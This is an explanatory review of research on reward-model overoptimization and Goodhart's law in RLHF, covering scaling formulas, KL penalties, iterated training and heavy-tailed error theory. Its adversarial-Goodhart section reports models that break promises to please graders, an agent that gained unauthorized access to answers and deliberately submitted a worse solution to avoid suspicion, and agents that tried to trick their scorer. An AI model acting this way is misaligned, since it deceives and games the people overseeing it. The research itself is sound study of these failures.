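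Policy size had less effect than Gao and colleagues expected. A stronger policy might be better at finding a proxy's mistakes, and so overoptimize sooner. They compared 1.2-billion and 6-billion-parameter policies, both optimized against the 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between its proxy and gold rewards was almost the same. A 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results.

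Gao, Schulman and Hilton suggest that optimization against a reward model may mainly reweight what the initial policy already does, in which case a larger policy would just be a better model of the human demonstrations. They tested only two policy sizes, so the comparison provides little evidence about far more capable policies. In a forum post about the paper, Gao called the evidence on this point "very preliminary".

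The choice of optimizer also looks less important when optimization is measured by proxy reward instead of KL. Reinforcement learning looks far slower than best-of-n when measured by KL, because each of its steps starts from where the previous one ended and its KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning had a larger proxy–gold gap at first, but its gold reward peaked higher.

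### The KL penalty

Developers often add a KL penalty to the reward, as the summarization team did, partly in the hope of preventing overoptimization. Gao and colleagues tested several penalty strengths with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. If the penalty steered the policy towards better responses, a penalized policy should earn a higher gold reward than an unpenalized one at the same KL. They found no measurable improvement, and the gold curves overlapped. A strong penalty stopped the policy at some point along the shared curve, so its effect on gold reward was like that of stopping training early.

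In a penalized run, the gold reward can therefore level off because the policy has stopped changing, regardless of how accurate the proxy is. Such a plateau isn't evidence that more optimization would be harmless.

At a given KL, however, penalized policies scored higher on the proxy than unpenalized ones. This made their proxy–gold gap larger, so the team left the penalty out of their other runs. A commenter on the forum post pointed out that the two kinds of training must therefore produce different policies that happen to get the same gold score. leogao had no firm explanation, but guessed that penalized runs take many more steps to reach the same KL and that something odd happens during those extra steps.

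The paper warns that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training algorithm. In the forum discussion, leogao said that the team had less confidence in this result than in their others. The overlap had also appeared in other environments, but not with some other settings. The team had judged the overlap by looking at the curves, without directly comparing penalized and early-stopped policies.

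Coste and colleagues found that a sufficiently large KL penalty eliminated the decline in their PPO runs but significantly reduced gold reward. This is compatible with early stopping, since a penalty strong enough to prevent any decline may halt the policy before it reaches its peak, but it is equally compatible with a penalty that makes training worse throughout. The original paper does not show that KL penalties never help.

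### What the formulas do not fit

The team's formulas fit the gold reward better than the proxy reward, even though the policy is trained only on the proxy. Proxy reward grows only roughly in proportion to d, and the best-of-n curve bends slightly, so a straight line fits it poorly. Fitting the gold formulas to the proxy scores gave much smaller values of β, and those fits consistently underestimated the proxy scores when extrapolated to higher KL. Gao and colleagues left the problem open. It also affects predictions of the proxy–gold gap, which require both scores.

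The reinforcement-learning formula also fails near the start of training. As d approaches zero, log d goes to minus infinity, so the slope of the curve becomes infinite, and the first tiny change to the policy would improve it at an unlimited rate. The formula is also implausible below 1 nat, where log d is negative and a larger β therefore increases the gold reward. Because α is the same for all proxies, the smallest and least accurate ones, which have the largest β, would give the best results in this range.

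Gao, Schulman and Hilton tried to fix the infinite initial slope by replacing log d with log(1 + d), but the resulting curves extrapolated substantially worse. They also tried a power law, R = d(α − βd^γ), which is the best-of-n formula when γ = 1. For reinforcement learning, the best fits had γ close to zero, where d^γ is approximately 1 + γ log d. The power law is then approximately the logarithmic formula with different coefficients, so the extra parameter added very little.

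The bad behaviour near zero matters for one of the paper's more practical suggestions. Developers can collect fresh comparisons partway through training and fit a new proxy to them, as Anthropic did. Suppose that α and β stay the same each time, and that the distances add up. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, the total gold reward is

R = k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

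Using k rounds instead of one long round raises the gold reward by βd log k. With the illustrative α = 1 and β = 0.4, splitting the distance to the single-round peak into four rounds would raise the gold reward from 1.79 to 4.28. The formula puts no limit on the gain, because each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. But the unlimited gains come entirely from the steep slope near zero, where the formula is known to be wrong, so Gao and colleagues say that the result can hold only up to some maximum k. They didn't test it, so the paper gives a reason to expect that refreshing the proxy would help, but no reliable estimate of how much.

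## Which variant of Goodhart's law the curves exhibit

The formulas for gold reward have two coefficients, α for the early rise and β for the later loss. Gao and colleagues suggest that, in Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy, α reflects regressional Goodhart and β mostly reflects extremal Goodhart. This is an interpretation of the measured curves and fitted coefficients. The only part that has been proved is that simple, well-behaved noise in the proxy can't make the gold reward fall.

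### Regressional Goodhart and the α term

Suppose that a response's proxy score is its gold reward X plus independent noise Z, and that both are normally distributed. Then the average gold reward of responses with a proxy score of x is

E[X | proxy = x] = E[X] + (x − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The bracket is the amount by which the proxy score exceeds its own average, and the fraction is the share of that excess expected to come from gold reward. If gold reward and noise are both normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the fraction is one half, as in the basketball example, so the expected gold reward at a proxy score of 4 is 2. A response could also reach 4 with a gold reward of 4 and no noise, but 2 of each is about 55 times as likely, because very good responses are rare.

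The fraction is smaller when the proxy is noisier. With a noise variance of 3, a proxy score of 4 predicts a gold reward of only 1. But the fraction is always positive, so a higher proxy score always predicts a higher gold reward. Gao and colleagues prove that the formula also holds approximately for non-normal noise that stays within a very narrow range.

The same assumptions yield a whole best-of-n curve, because the average highest score among n normal draws is known. In the standard normal case, half of that average is gold reward.

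| n | d | Proxy score | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 6.04 | 3.02 |

Both scores rise almost in a straight line with d, the gold reward half as steeply as the proxy. Fitting the best-of-n formula to the gold column would give an α just over 0.9 and a β of almost zero. If this were the only effect in the experiments, the gold reward would never have peaked. Gao and colleagues rightly conclude that either the noise violates their assumptions, as heavy-tailed noise would, or another kind of Goodhart effect is involved.

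Their reading of α is less secure. They suggest that the difference between the proxy score's slope and α measures the amount of regressional Goodhart, since proxy scores grow roughly in proportion to d. In the table, the slope is about 1.9 and α is about 0.9. However, a straight line fits the real proxy scores poorly, so their slope is uncertain.

The difference also depends on how the scores are scaled. In the example, halving every proxy score would close the gap without changing which responses best-of-n chooses. Gao and colleagues rescaled their proxies, which should remove at least some of this kind of gap. Any remaining difference in slope therefore does not directly measure how noisy the proxy is.

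Under a regressional account with normal gold reward and noise, two proxies with the same accuracy should lose the same share of their apparent gains. Accuracy is the share of response pairs that the proxy ranks as the gold model does. Both accuracy and the formula's fraction depend only on the ratio of the noise variance to the gold reward variance. A proxy ranks 75% of random pairs correctly when the two variances are equal, and two thirds correctly when the noise variance is three times as large.

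Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, derived a relationship of this kind and compared it with experiments. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the labels for each. They then optimized a policy against each reward model and used each in turn as the gold standard for the other nine. More accurate proxies generally produced better policies (the rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO), but proxies of similar accuracy could differ considerably in how much they overoptimized. Normally distributed noise is evidently not the whole explanation, but these results don't show what else is involved.

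### Extremal Goodhart and the β term

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization leads to responses unlike those the proxy learned from. Their example is answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may reward length without limit, even though extra length stops helping beyond some point. In other experiments, they had seen optimized policies write very long answers to questions that called for short ones.

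Demski and Garrabrant compare the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation. An invented example with no noise shows how extrapolation alone can produce a decline. Suppose an answer's gold reward depends only on its length x and equals x − 0.1x², and the proxy has learned from answers with x below 1. In that range the gold reward is almost a straight line, so the proxy scores each answer as x. As answers lengthen, the gold reward peaks at 2.5 when x is 5 and returns to zero when x is 10, while the proxy score keeps rising. If optimization lengthened answers in proportion to d, the gold reward would trace a parabola, as in the best-of-n formula.

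This shows that extremal Goodhart could have produced the curves, but their shape is weak evidence for any particular cause, because a parabola is about the simplest curve with a peak. Gao and colleagues write that they "expect" extremal Goodhart to be primarily responsible for the decline and for most of β. They did not test this separately, for instance by checking whether the proxy ranks responses from a heavily optimized policy less accurately than it ranks ordinary responses.

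Gao et al.'s best evidence that β reflects extremal Goodhart is that it falls smoothly as the proxy gets larger, which they interpret as improved robustness. That fits Manheim and Garrabrant's account, in which an oversimplified model is one of two causes of extremal Goodhart. But larger proxies probably also make smaller errors on familiar responses, so the trend would look similar if β partly reflected noise.

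The true reward can decline even if the proxy is no less accurate on unfamiliar outputs. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a geometric case where the proxy and the true reward are both fixed linear functions, and the true reward can stop rising because the set of possible policies has edges.

### Causal and adversarial Goodhart

Gao and colleagues treat causal Goodhart as a generalization of the regressional variant. Suppose informative answers tend to be long, but people value the information, not the length. A proxy that rewards length will favour long answers, including some that are no more informative than a short one. They say this would behave much like regressional Goodhart in the experiments, so the curves can't show which of the two occurred.

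Manheim and Garrabrant define causal Goodhart differently, as requiring an intervention rather than mere selection. By that definition, best-of-n sampling can't produce causal Goodhart, because it only picks among responses the initial policy has already written. Reinforcement learning changes how the policy writes, which is closer to an intervention. It could teach the policy to pad its answers, breaking the link between length and information that held in the original data. This effect need not look regressional, since Manheim and Garrabrant allow that extreme interventions can do worse than moderate ones.

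Adversarial Goodhart is the only variant Gao and colleagues did not expect to find, because they considered their models too weak to manipulate the proxy. They thought it plausible that later systems would become able to do so, perhaps abruptly, and that the scaling laws might then break down, so they advise caution in extrapolating the curves.

### Whether the effects separate

In the discussion under leogao's forum post about the paper, a commenter objected to this reading of the coefficients. The commenter saw no reason why Goodhart effects should separate so neatly into terms of a formula, but didn't have an example ready. The reply conceded most of the point. It said that at least some of the regressional effect can be cleanly separated when the proxy is the gold reward plus noise that satisfies the paper's assumptions, but that the rest is "a bit blurry".

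To build an example of the kind the commenter wanted, suppose that 99% of responses are ordinary and follow the standard normal case. The other 1% are strange responses with the same spread of gold reward, but the proxy's noise on them has a variance of 7. At a proxy score of 4, most responses are still ordinary, and the average gold reward is about 1.9. At a proxy score of 8, nearly all are strange, and the average has dropped to 1.0. This decline, which would contribute to β, can accurately be called regressional, because the proxy is selecting for noise, or extremal, because optimization has reached unusual responses that the proxy scores inaccurately.

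Experiments have mixed the two effects as well. Labelling errors seem like a typical source of regressional Goodhart, but when Coste and colleagues added them to their comparisons, a decline appeared under best-of-n, which the mapping would attribute to β. This is probably because a reward model trained on bad labels learns less about what makes a response good, and so also extrapolates worse.

A further problem with the reinforcement-learning formula, R = d(α − β log d), is that the split between its two terms depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.4 with KL in nats. Measuring KL in bits makes every d about 20% larger, and the same curve then has α = 0.89 and β = 0.33. The change of unit should shrink both coefficients by 17%, but α shrinks by only 11% because part of the β term moves into it. A coefficient that measured only regressional Goodhart would shrink by the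 full 17%. The best-of-n formula doesn't have this problem, because changing the unit only rescales each term.

Extremal Goodhart may still cause most of the decline, and Manheim and Garrabrant say that the variants often occur together. But α and β describe the shape of a curve, and neither measures a single variant.

### Iterated training as a test

The mapping leads to one prediction that experiments could contradict. In the formula for iterated training, where developers periodically refresh the proxy, the gain from k rounds is βd log k, which depends on β but not α. leogao summarized this as predicting that iterated training will reduce extremal but not regressional Goodhart. That makes intuitive sense, because fresh comparisons make unfamiliar responses familiar, while a proxy trained on the same amount of data should be about as noisy as before.

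Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the most relevant experiment in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). They optimized a 410-million-parameter policy with PPO for four rounds, mostly against 70-million-parameter proxies. Before each round, the latest policy generated new responses, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled them, and they trained a new proxy. In the most successful version, they trained the proxy on all the comparisons collected so far and restarted the policy from its original state.

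With that version, the proxy–gold gap narrowed from round to round and the gold reward improved at a given KL, though the gains levelled off after about three rounds. The biggest difference came late in training. In the first round, gold reward collapsed beyond about 200 nats and became negative, but in the fourth it stayed positive. This pattern is consistent with a fall in β. More data can't be the only reason, because proxies trained on the same amount of data, using only the newest comparisons, also prevented the collapse.

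Wolf and colleagues also compared the distributions of proxy and gold scores during training. In every round, the two distributions grew more alike until the policy's responses resembled those the proxy was trained on, then diverged again as KL increased. This is closer to direct evidence for extremal Goodhart than anything in the 2022 paper, because it links the mismatch to distance from the training data. The evidence is incomplete because two sets of scores can have the same distribution but rank individual responses differently.

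The other half of the prediction, that retraining does not change the regressional part, remains untested. Wolf and colleagues did not fit α and β to each round, and a change in either could narrow the gap. Their best version also breaks both assumptions behind the prediction, that distances are additive and that coefficients are constant. It restarts the policy, so the distances are not additive, and any improvement must then come from a better proxy, which changes the coefficients.

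When Wolf and colleagues did continue from the latest policy, they got their worst results. The policy overoptimized early and never recovered, and its average gold reward did not exceed zero in the third and fourth rounds. This doesn't refute the formula, which predicts a benefit from splitting a given distance into shorter stretches. If a single round goes so far that its gold reward turns negative, the formula predicts that another round of the same length will lower the reward further. But Wolf and colleagues attribute part of the failure to the policy's responses becoming less varied after prolonged training, which the formula doesn't account for.

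Two papers from 2026 give more reason to doubt that the coefficients stay constant. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that retraining can reinforce the errors a policy exploits, because the policy determines which responses the next reward model is trained on. In a small simulation with a known true utility, standard iterated training first approached the best solution and then drifted away from it. This was especially likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true utility, and a larger reward model could substantially improve the outcome.

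They also used a 1-billion-parameter language model to test a correction that discourages a policy from exploiting errors in this way. A judge model preferred the corrected policy's answers to those from standard iterated training in 63% of decided comparisons. That version needed access to the simulated true preferences when selecting responses, and a version without that access won 55%. These results show that standard iterated training left room for improvement, but not that it lowered gold reward.

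In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), retraining worked slowly against a bias in the preference data that reinforcement learning amplified. New comparisons diluted the bias, but the second and third rounds amplified it about as much as the first had. The fourth amplified it more slowly, and only the fifth suppressed it substantially, which also meant smaller gains in response quality. The formula predicts a benefit from the first retraining onwards, with each additional round helping less than the last. The results didn't follow that pattern, but the comparison is loose because the experiment tracked a bias and not a gold reward.

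### Evidence on adversarial Goodhart since 2022

The assumption that models are too weak for adversarial Goodhart has held up less well. A model can deliberately manipulate its grader only if it has some idea of what the grader rewards and acts on it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested for this, defining reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards.

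To change those beliefs, the team from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. The documents taught one copy that graders reward completing the task at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and taught the other the reverse. Both copies faced a task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. Because the documents gave the grader and OpenAI's leadership opposing wishes, a general wish to please whoever is in charge can't explain a consistent preference for the grader's side.

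The models were checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 reasoning model, before any safety training. A late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that graders reward task completion, and 9% when it had learned that they reward honesty. An earlier checkpoint did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader also rose during training, while preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little.

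Højmark and colleagues' accompanying post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). A model can reward hack by skipping difficult tests out of habit, without thinking about a grader, and a reward-seeking model can behave well as long as it believes that good behaviour earns reward. Reward-seeking is therefore a step towards adversarial Goodhart but not an instance of it.

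Some models have gone further. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report of a model that gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a summary of the same title that agents had made sustained efforts to trick the program that scored them.

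Neither the o3 experiment nor the METR investigation plotted gold reward against KL or proxy score, so they can't show whether manipulation would change the shape of the curves or cause the sudden break that Gao and colleagues thought possible. But they do undermine the reason for ignoring adversarial Goodhart. The 2022 curves almost certainly don't include it, but a curve measured today with a frontier model as the policy might.

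### Measurements that would tell the variants apart

Researchers could make most of the missing measurements, because a gold model can easily score any response. For regressional Goodhart, they could score a large sample of ordinary responses with both models and estimate how much of the variation in proxy scores is noise. The formula then predicts the gold reward at every higher proxy score. If the actual gold reward is lower than predicted, the difference needs another explanation. The same sample would also show whether the proxy's errors are close to normally distributed.

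Extremal Goodhart predicts that the proxy gets worse at ranking responses as the policy moves away from the proxy's training data. Researchers could test this by taking pairs of responses from the policy at several distances and counting how often the proxy and the gold model agree on the better one. The pairs would need to differ by similar amounts of gold reward at each distance. Otherwise agreement might fall just because optimized responses are closer in quality, as probably happened with the optimized summaries in the 2020 experiment. Researchers could then test the iterated-training prediction directly by fitting α and β before and after retraining the proxy on a fixed number of fresh comparisons.

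Researchers would have to edit responses to detect causal Goodhart, since correlations alone can't reveal it. They could pad answers to various lengths without adding information and score each version with both the proxy and gold reward models. If the proxy score rises and the gold score doesn't, even at lengths common in the training data, then the proxy rewards length, which correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Restricting the test to those lengths would exclude extremal effects.

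A test for adversarial Goodhart would change the policy's beliefs about the proxy without changing the proxy itself. The method of Højmark and colleagues could be used to give two copies of a policy opposite beliefs about what the reward model favours, before training both against that same reward model. The documents used to instil these beliefs might also change the copies' behaviour from the outset, so each copy's gold reward would have to be compared with its own starting value. If the two gold curves still diverged early in training, before the actual rewards had corrected the false beliefs, the policy's beliefs about the reward model would be affecting the curve.

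## When optimizing a flawed proxy lowers the true reward and when it does not

Language-model experiments rarely establish how the proxy's errors are distributed. In a mathematical model, researchers can choose that distribution and check whether an imperfect proxy is enough to make the true reward fall. The simplest such model, already used for regressional Goodhart, defines the proxy score as the true reward plus an error, and optimization as keeping only responses whose proxy score exceeds a threshold.

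### Error that is independent of the true reward

El-Mhamdi and Hoang begin with the case where the proxy's error is unrelated to a response's true reward. They track how the correlation between the proxy and the true reward among the top-scoring responses changes as that group shrinks.

If the true reward and the proxy's error are both normal with equal variance, the correlation between proxy and true reward is 0.71 over all responses, about 0.30 in the top 1% by proxy score, and about 0.18 in the top millionth. It falls because the remaining responses have nearly the same proxy score, so noise accounts for most of the differences between them. The average true reward still rises, from 1.9 standard deviations above the mean in the top 1% to 3.5 in the top millionth. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a very weak Goodhart's law. Goodhart's original remark about a collapsing regularity arguably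 fits the falling correlation, even though harder optimization always raises the average true reward in this case.

With exponential error, the average true reward levels off as the threshold rises. Suppose the true reward is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Once the threshold is above 1, every response needs a positive error to pass, and the amount by which a passing response clears the threshold doesn't depend on how large an error it needed. Among passing responses, the proxy score therefore has exactly zero correlation with the true reward, and raising the threshold further doesn't change the average true reward, which is about 0.9 if the average error is 0.1.

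The true reward declines when the error follows a power law, which makes very large errors much more common. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, the probability density of an error of size x is proportional to x^−3.5. Among responses that pass a threshold of 4, those with a true reward of 0 have an average proxy score of about 6.7, and those with a true reward of 1 have an average of 6.0. The worse responses need a larger error to pass, and under a power law, the larger the error needed, the further the actual error tends to exceed it. The proxy score and true reward are therefore negatively correlated among high-scoring responses. As the threshold rises, the average true reward first increases, then falls sharply and returns to its starting value of 0.5.

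If the true reward also follows a power law, the correlation among top scores approaches 1 when the error has the thinner tail and becomes negative when the error has the thicker tail. Reaching a negative correlation can take a great deal of optimization. In an example with small errors, it happened only in about the top one in four million responses, well beyond the best-of-60,000 that Gao and colleagues reached.

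When the true reward is bounded, optimizing the proxy can start to lower it much sooner. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that if the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of 0.99, keeping less than the top 14% by proxy score may be counterproductive. Keeping only the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. A high correlation over ordinary responses is therefore poor evidence that a proxy is safe to optimize.

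Thomas and Kwa (2023) explain in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* why tails matter. Under a normal distribution, each additional unit is harder to obtain than the last, so a very high total of true reward and error most likely combines a fairly good response with a fairly large error. Under a heavy-tailed distribution, each additional unit is easier to obtain, so a very high total most likely comes from one enormous component, which is almost always error if the error has the heavier tail.

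In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) simulated best-of-n sampling, with n up to 65,536, to test when optimizing a flawed proxy lowers the true reward. They gave the true reward twice the standard deviation of the error, so that it accounted for most of the variation in ordinary proxy scores. When the error was normally distributed, the true reward kept rising as n increased. When the error was moderately heavy-tailed, the true reward rose and then declined in all six combinations they tried, with the decline usually starting at an n between about 100 and 1,000. When the error was extremely heavy-tailed, the true reward never rose significantly above its starting value.

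### Unlimited proxy reward at almost no KL

Kwa and colleagues proved that a KL penalty alone can't guarantee an improvement in true reward if the proxy's error is heavy-tailed. By their definition, a distribution is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that

e^(sx) · P(error > x) → ∞ for every s > 0

Their proof constructs a policy that behaves almost exactly like the initial one but occasionally produces a response with an enormous proxy score. Suppose that proxy scores initially average zero. Pick a large score t and raise the probability of exceeding it to c/t, leaving the relative odds of responses on each side of t unchanged. These rare responses alone contribute at least c to the average proxy score, because each is worth more than t. The KL is approximately

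KL ≈ (c/t) · log[ (c/t) / P(initial score > t) ]

The table shows the result for c = 10. The initial chance of exceeding t is t⁻³ in the power-law case and e⁻ᵗ in the exponential case.

| t | New chance of exceeding t | KL with power-law scores (nats) | KL with exponential scores (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

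In every row, average proxy reward rises by at least 10 points. With power-law scores, the KL divergence this requires approaches zero as t grows. A larger c would give a larger gain, and the required KL divergence would still approach zero. With exponential scores, it stays near 10 nats.

In the last row, the policy behaves ordinarily about 99,999 times out of 100,000. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average can barely change at such a small KL, so the policy can reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no gain in true reward. Kwa and colleagues show that the construction also works for language models, where the reward depends only on the finished text.

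The theorem shows that such policies exist but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary KL penalty, the proxy reward and the KL would more likely both grow without limit, and the true reward might still rise. They consider failure more likely if developers hold the KL near a fixed target. A policy can then raise its proxy reward by making rare exploits more extreme while its ordinary responses get worse, though they support this with a toy model rather than a proof.

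They also produced the failure deliberately. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model with PPO, treated a reward model's score as the true reward, and added a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared to form the proxy. They adjusted the penalty during training to keep KL near 0.5. Midway through, the text was reasonable but used "the" more often than usual. Later, the model filled its responses with the word, and the proxy reward exceeded a billion. They note that capping the reward would have prevented this.

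Restricting chi-squared divergence instead of KL might also work. A comment under Thomas and Kwa's post reports that Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues later proved that this limits the proxy–gold gap. Chi-squared divergence penalizes large increases in probability much more heavily than KL does. For the policy in the last row of the table, it is about 100 million.

With light-tailed, independent error, KL regularization does succeed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward has no upper limit, the optimal policy's average true reward grows without limit as the penalty weakens. In the equal-variance normal case, a penalty coefficient of 0.5 gives a gain of 2 in true reward at 4 nats, and a coefficient of 0.1 gives a gain of 10 at 100 nats. The true reward therefore rises in a straight line with d, the square root of KL. (Exponential error counts as light-tailed under their definition,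 but no optimal policy exists once the penalty is weak enough, so the theorem really needs thinner tails.)

### No gain or a decline

Kwa and colleagues call an outcome "catastrophic" if it is no better than the starting point. A commenter on the earlier post objected that this isn't very bad, and that an AI company might take the theorem as reassurance that optimization does no harm at worst. The reply said the term echoed "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses one skill while learning another. It added that a model no better aligned than its base model would still be a bad outcome, particularly if it were highly capable.

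The theorem about vanishing KL compares a policy only with the initial one, not with the policies in between, so it does not show a decline in true reward. When heavy-tailed error is combined with a rising threshold, true reward does decline, because stronger selection undoes the improvement that moderate selection produced.

If the proxy's error is independent of the true reward, selecting for high proxy scores can't push the average true reward below its starting value, however heavy the error's tails. Consider two responses with true rewards of 1 and 2. Their errors have the same distribution, so the better response is always at least as likely to pass the threshold, and selection can't favour worse responses overall. The same reasoning applies to best-of-n sampling, so independent error couldn't explain a best-of-n experiment in which the gold reward fell clearly below its starting value.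 The conclusion is less secure for reinforcement learning, which can change a policy in ways that don't depend only on each response's proxy score.

### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues measured the score distributions of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama 2 chat model. The smaller model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama texts were approximately normal. The distribution of Starling's scores on random tokens was ambiguous.

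Random samples seldom reach the far tail, so the researchers also ran an automated search for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best sequence scored only about 2.2, and the Llama model would almost never have written it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL of about 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so others may have more extreme scores.

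These measurements describe the proxy's scores, so heavy-tailed errors could be hidden if the true reward happened to cancel them, though Kwa and colleagues consider this unlikely. Their theorem predicts no decline if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward. They therefore suggest that the decline in the 2022 experiments occurred because the errors depended on the true reward. That explanation is plausible but untested, and the measurements cover only two reward models.

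### Error that depends on the true reward

The independence assumption is convenient but poorly justified for reward models. A commenter on Thomas and Kwa's post gave the example of smiles as a proxy for happiness. Smiles usually indicate happy people, but they would not in a world full of artificial smiling faces. The resulting error would have a very different pattern from independent noise.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They classify outcomes mainly by how the average true reward changes as the threshold rises towards its limit.

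| Case | Average true reward | Correlation among top scores |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Reaches its maximum | Stays positive |
| Benign | Reaches its maximum | Falls to zero |
| Weak | Stays below its maximum | Not specified |
| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Not specified |

"Strong" has a narrower meaning here than in the 2024 paper by El-Mhamdi and Hoang. Their power-law example with a bounded true reward was strong because the correlation became negative and further optimization did harm. Under the new definitions it is weak, since the true reward returns to its average, not its minimum. The exponential example, which levels off at 0.9 without falling, is also weak. The new categories describe only where a curve ends, so a plateau and a decline can both count as weak.

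Majka and El-Mhamdi first consider a true reward and an error that are jointly normal but correlated. At a high threshold, the average true reward is approximately

threshold × [Var(true) + Cov] / [Var(true) + Var(error) + 2 Cov]

where Cov is the covariance between the true reward and the error. Suppose the true reward has a variance of 4 and the error a variance of 1. The multiplier is 0.8 with no covariance, 0.71 with a covariance of 1, and 1.25 with a covariance of −1.5. In the last case the true reward exceeds the proxy score, because good responses tend to receive scores that are too low. As long as the true reward varies more than the error, the multiplier is positive and the case is benign.

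If the error varies more than the true reward, a sufficiently negative covariance between them makes the multiplier negative. The expected true reward then falls from the outset as the proxy increases. It can't rise at first and then fall, because when two variables are jointly normal, the expected value of one is a linear function of the other.

That guarantee fails if the size of the error varies with quality, even if the errors are normally distributed with mean zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy's error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 for responses within one unit of the mean, and zero for all others.

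In a numerical calculation, the average true reward peaks and then falls as the proxy-score threshold rises. It is about 0.74 among responses scoring above 1, but only about 0.32 among those scoring above 4. If the larger errors applied to every response, these averages would be 0.49 and 0.98. The decline therefore happens because the proxy is perfectly accurate on the best responses. At a high threshold, mediocre responses with large errors greatly outnumber excellent ones. If excellent responses could have large errors too, enough of them would pass to raise the average.

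(Kwa and colleagues say that the average eventually approaches 0. It should creep back up towards 1, because among the mediocre responses, those closest to 1 need the smallest errors. Their main point survives, since the true reward no longer grows without limit.)

Dependence between the true reward and the proxy's error can also push the true reward below its starting value. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's other example, the true reward follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, and low-quality responses are more likely to have large errors. Raising the proxy-score threshold then favours those responses, and the average true reward falls towards zero, its minimum. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the error has a thinner tail. Doubling the threshold divides the average true reward by four for one tail shape and by eight for a thinner one.

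This reverses the pattern one might expect from the independent case, but the example was built to have large errors on bad responses. It doesn't establish that dependent heavy-tailed error always has this effect, but it does show that how error relates to quality can matter as much as how heavy the tail is.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which the true reward has no lower limit and the error has a heavier tail for worse responses. The average true reward then falls without limit as optimization continues. The error has the same mean and variance at every level of quality, so measuring the average size of a proxy's errors would not predict this decline.

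### A decline without any noise

The true reward can decline even without random error. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski and colleagues study small simulated environments, such as a grid where an agent moves towards a goal or a tree where it chooses branches. Both the proxy and the true reward are fixed and known. The researchers could calculate optimal policies, so training failures didn't complicate the results.

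Optimization pressure here measures how closely the policy approaches the best possible policy for the proxy. The agent acts at random at zero pressure and maximizes the proxy at maximum pressure. In between, one method rewards the agent for keeping some randomness in its actions, and another makes it choose actions with higher expected proxy reward more often. For regularization strength α, the pressure is e^(−α). The scale therefore differs from KL, though both start from an unoptimized policy.

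For each environment, one study randomly sampled a true reward and a second reward, then blended them in different proportions to create ten proxies. It measured the drop in true reward as the highest value reached at any optimization pressure minus the value at maximum pressure. A drop occurred in 19.3% of 30,400 cases.

Maximizing an imperfect proxy produced no decline in the true reward in about four cases out of five, although the paper's abstract describes Goodhart's law as predicting a decline beyond some critical point. This proportion does not estimate the risk for language models, because it depends on the environments and rewards that the researchers sampled. When the proxy was closer to the true reward, drops were smaller and tended to start later. The number of states in the environment made no significant difference.

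One geometric explanation describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with less weight on later steps. The total reward is a linear function of these frequencies, and the possible combinations of frequencies form a region with flat sides. Optimization moves the policy through this region in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. When the policy reaches a side, it must turn and follow that side, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

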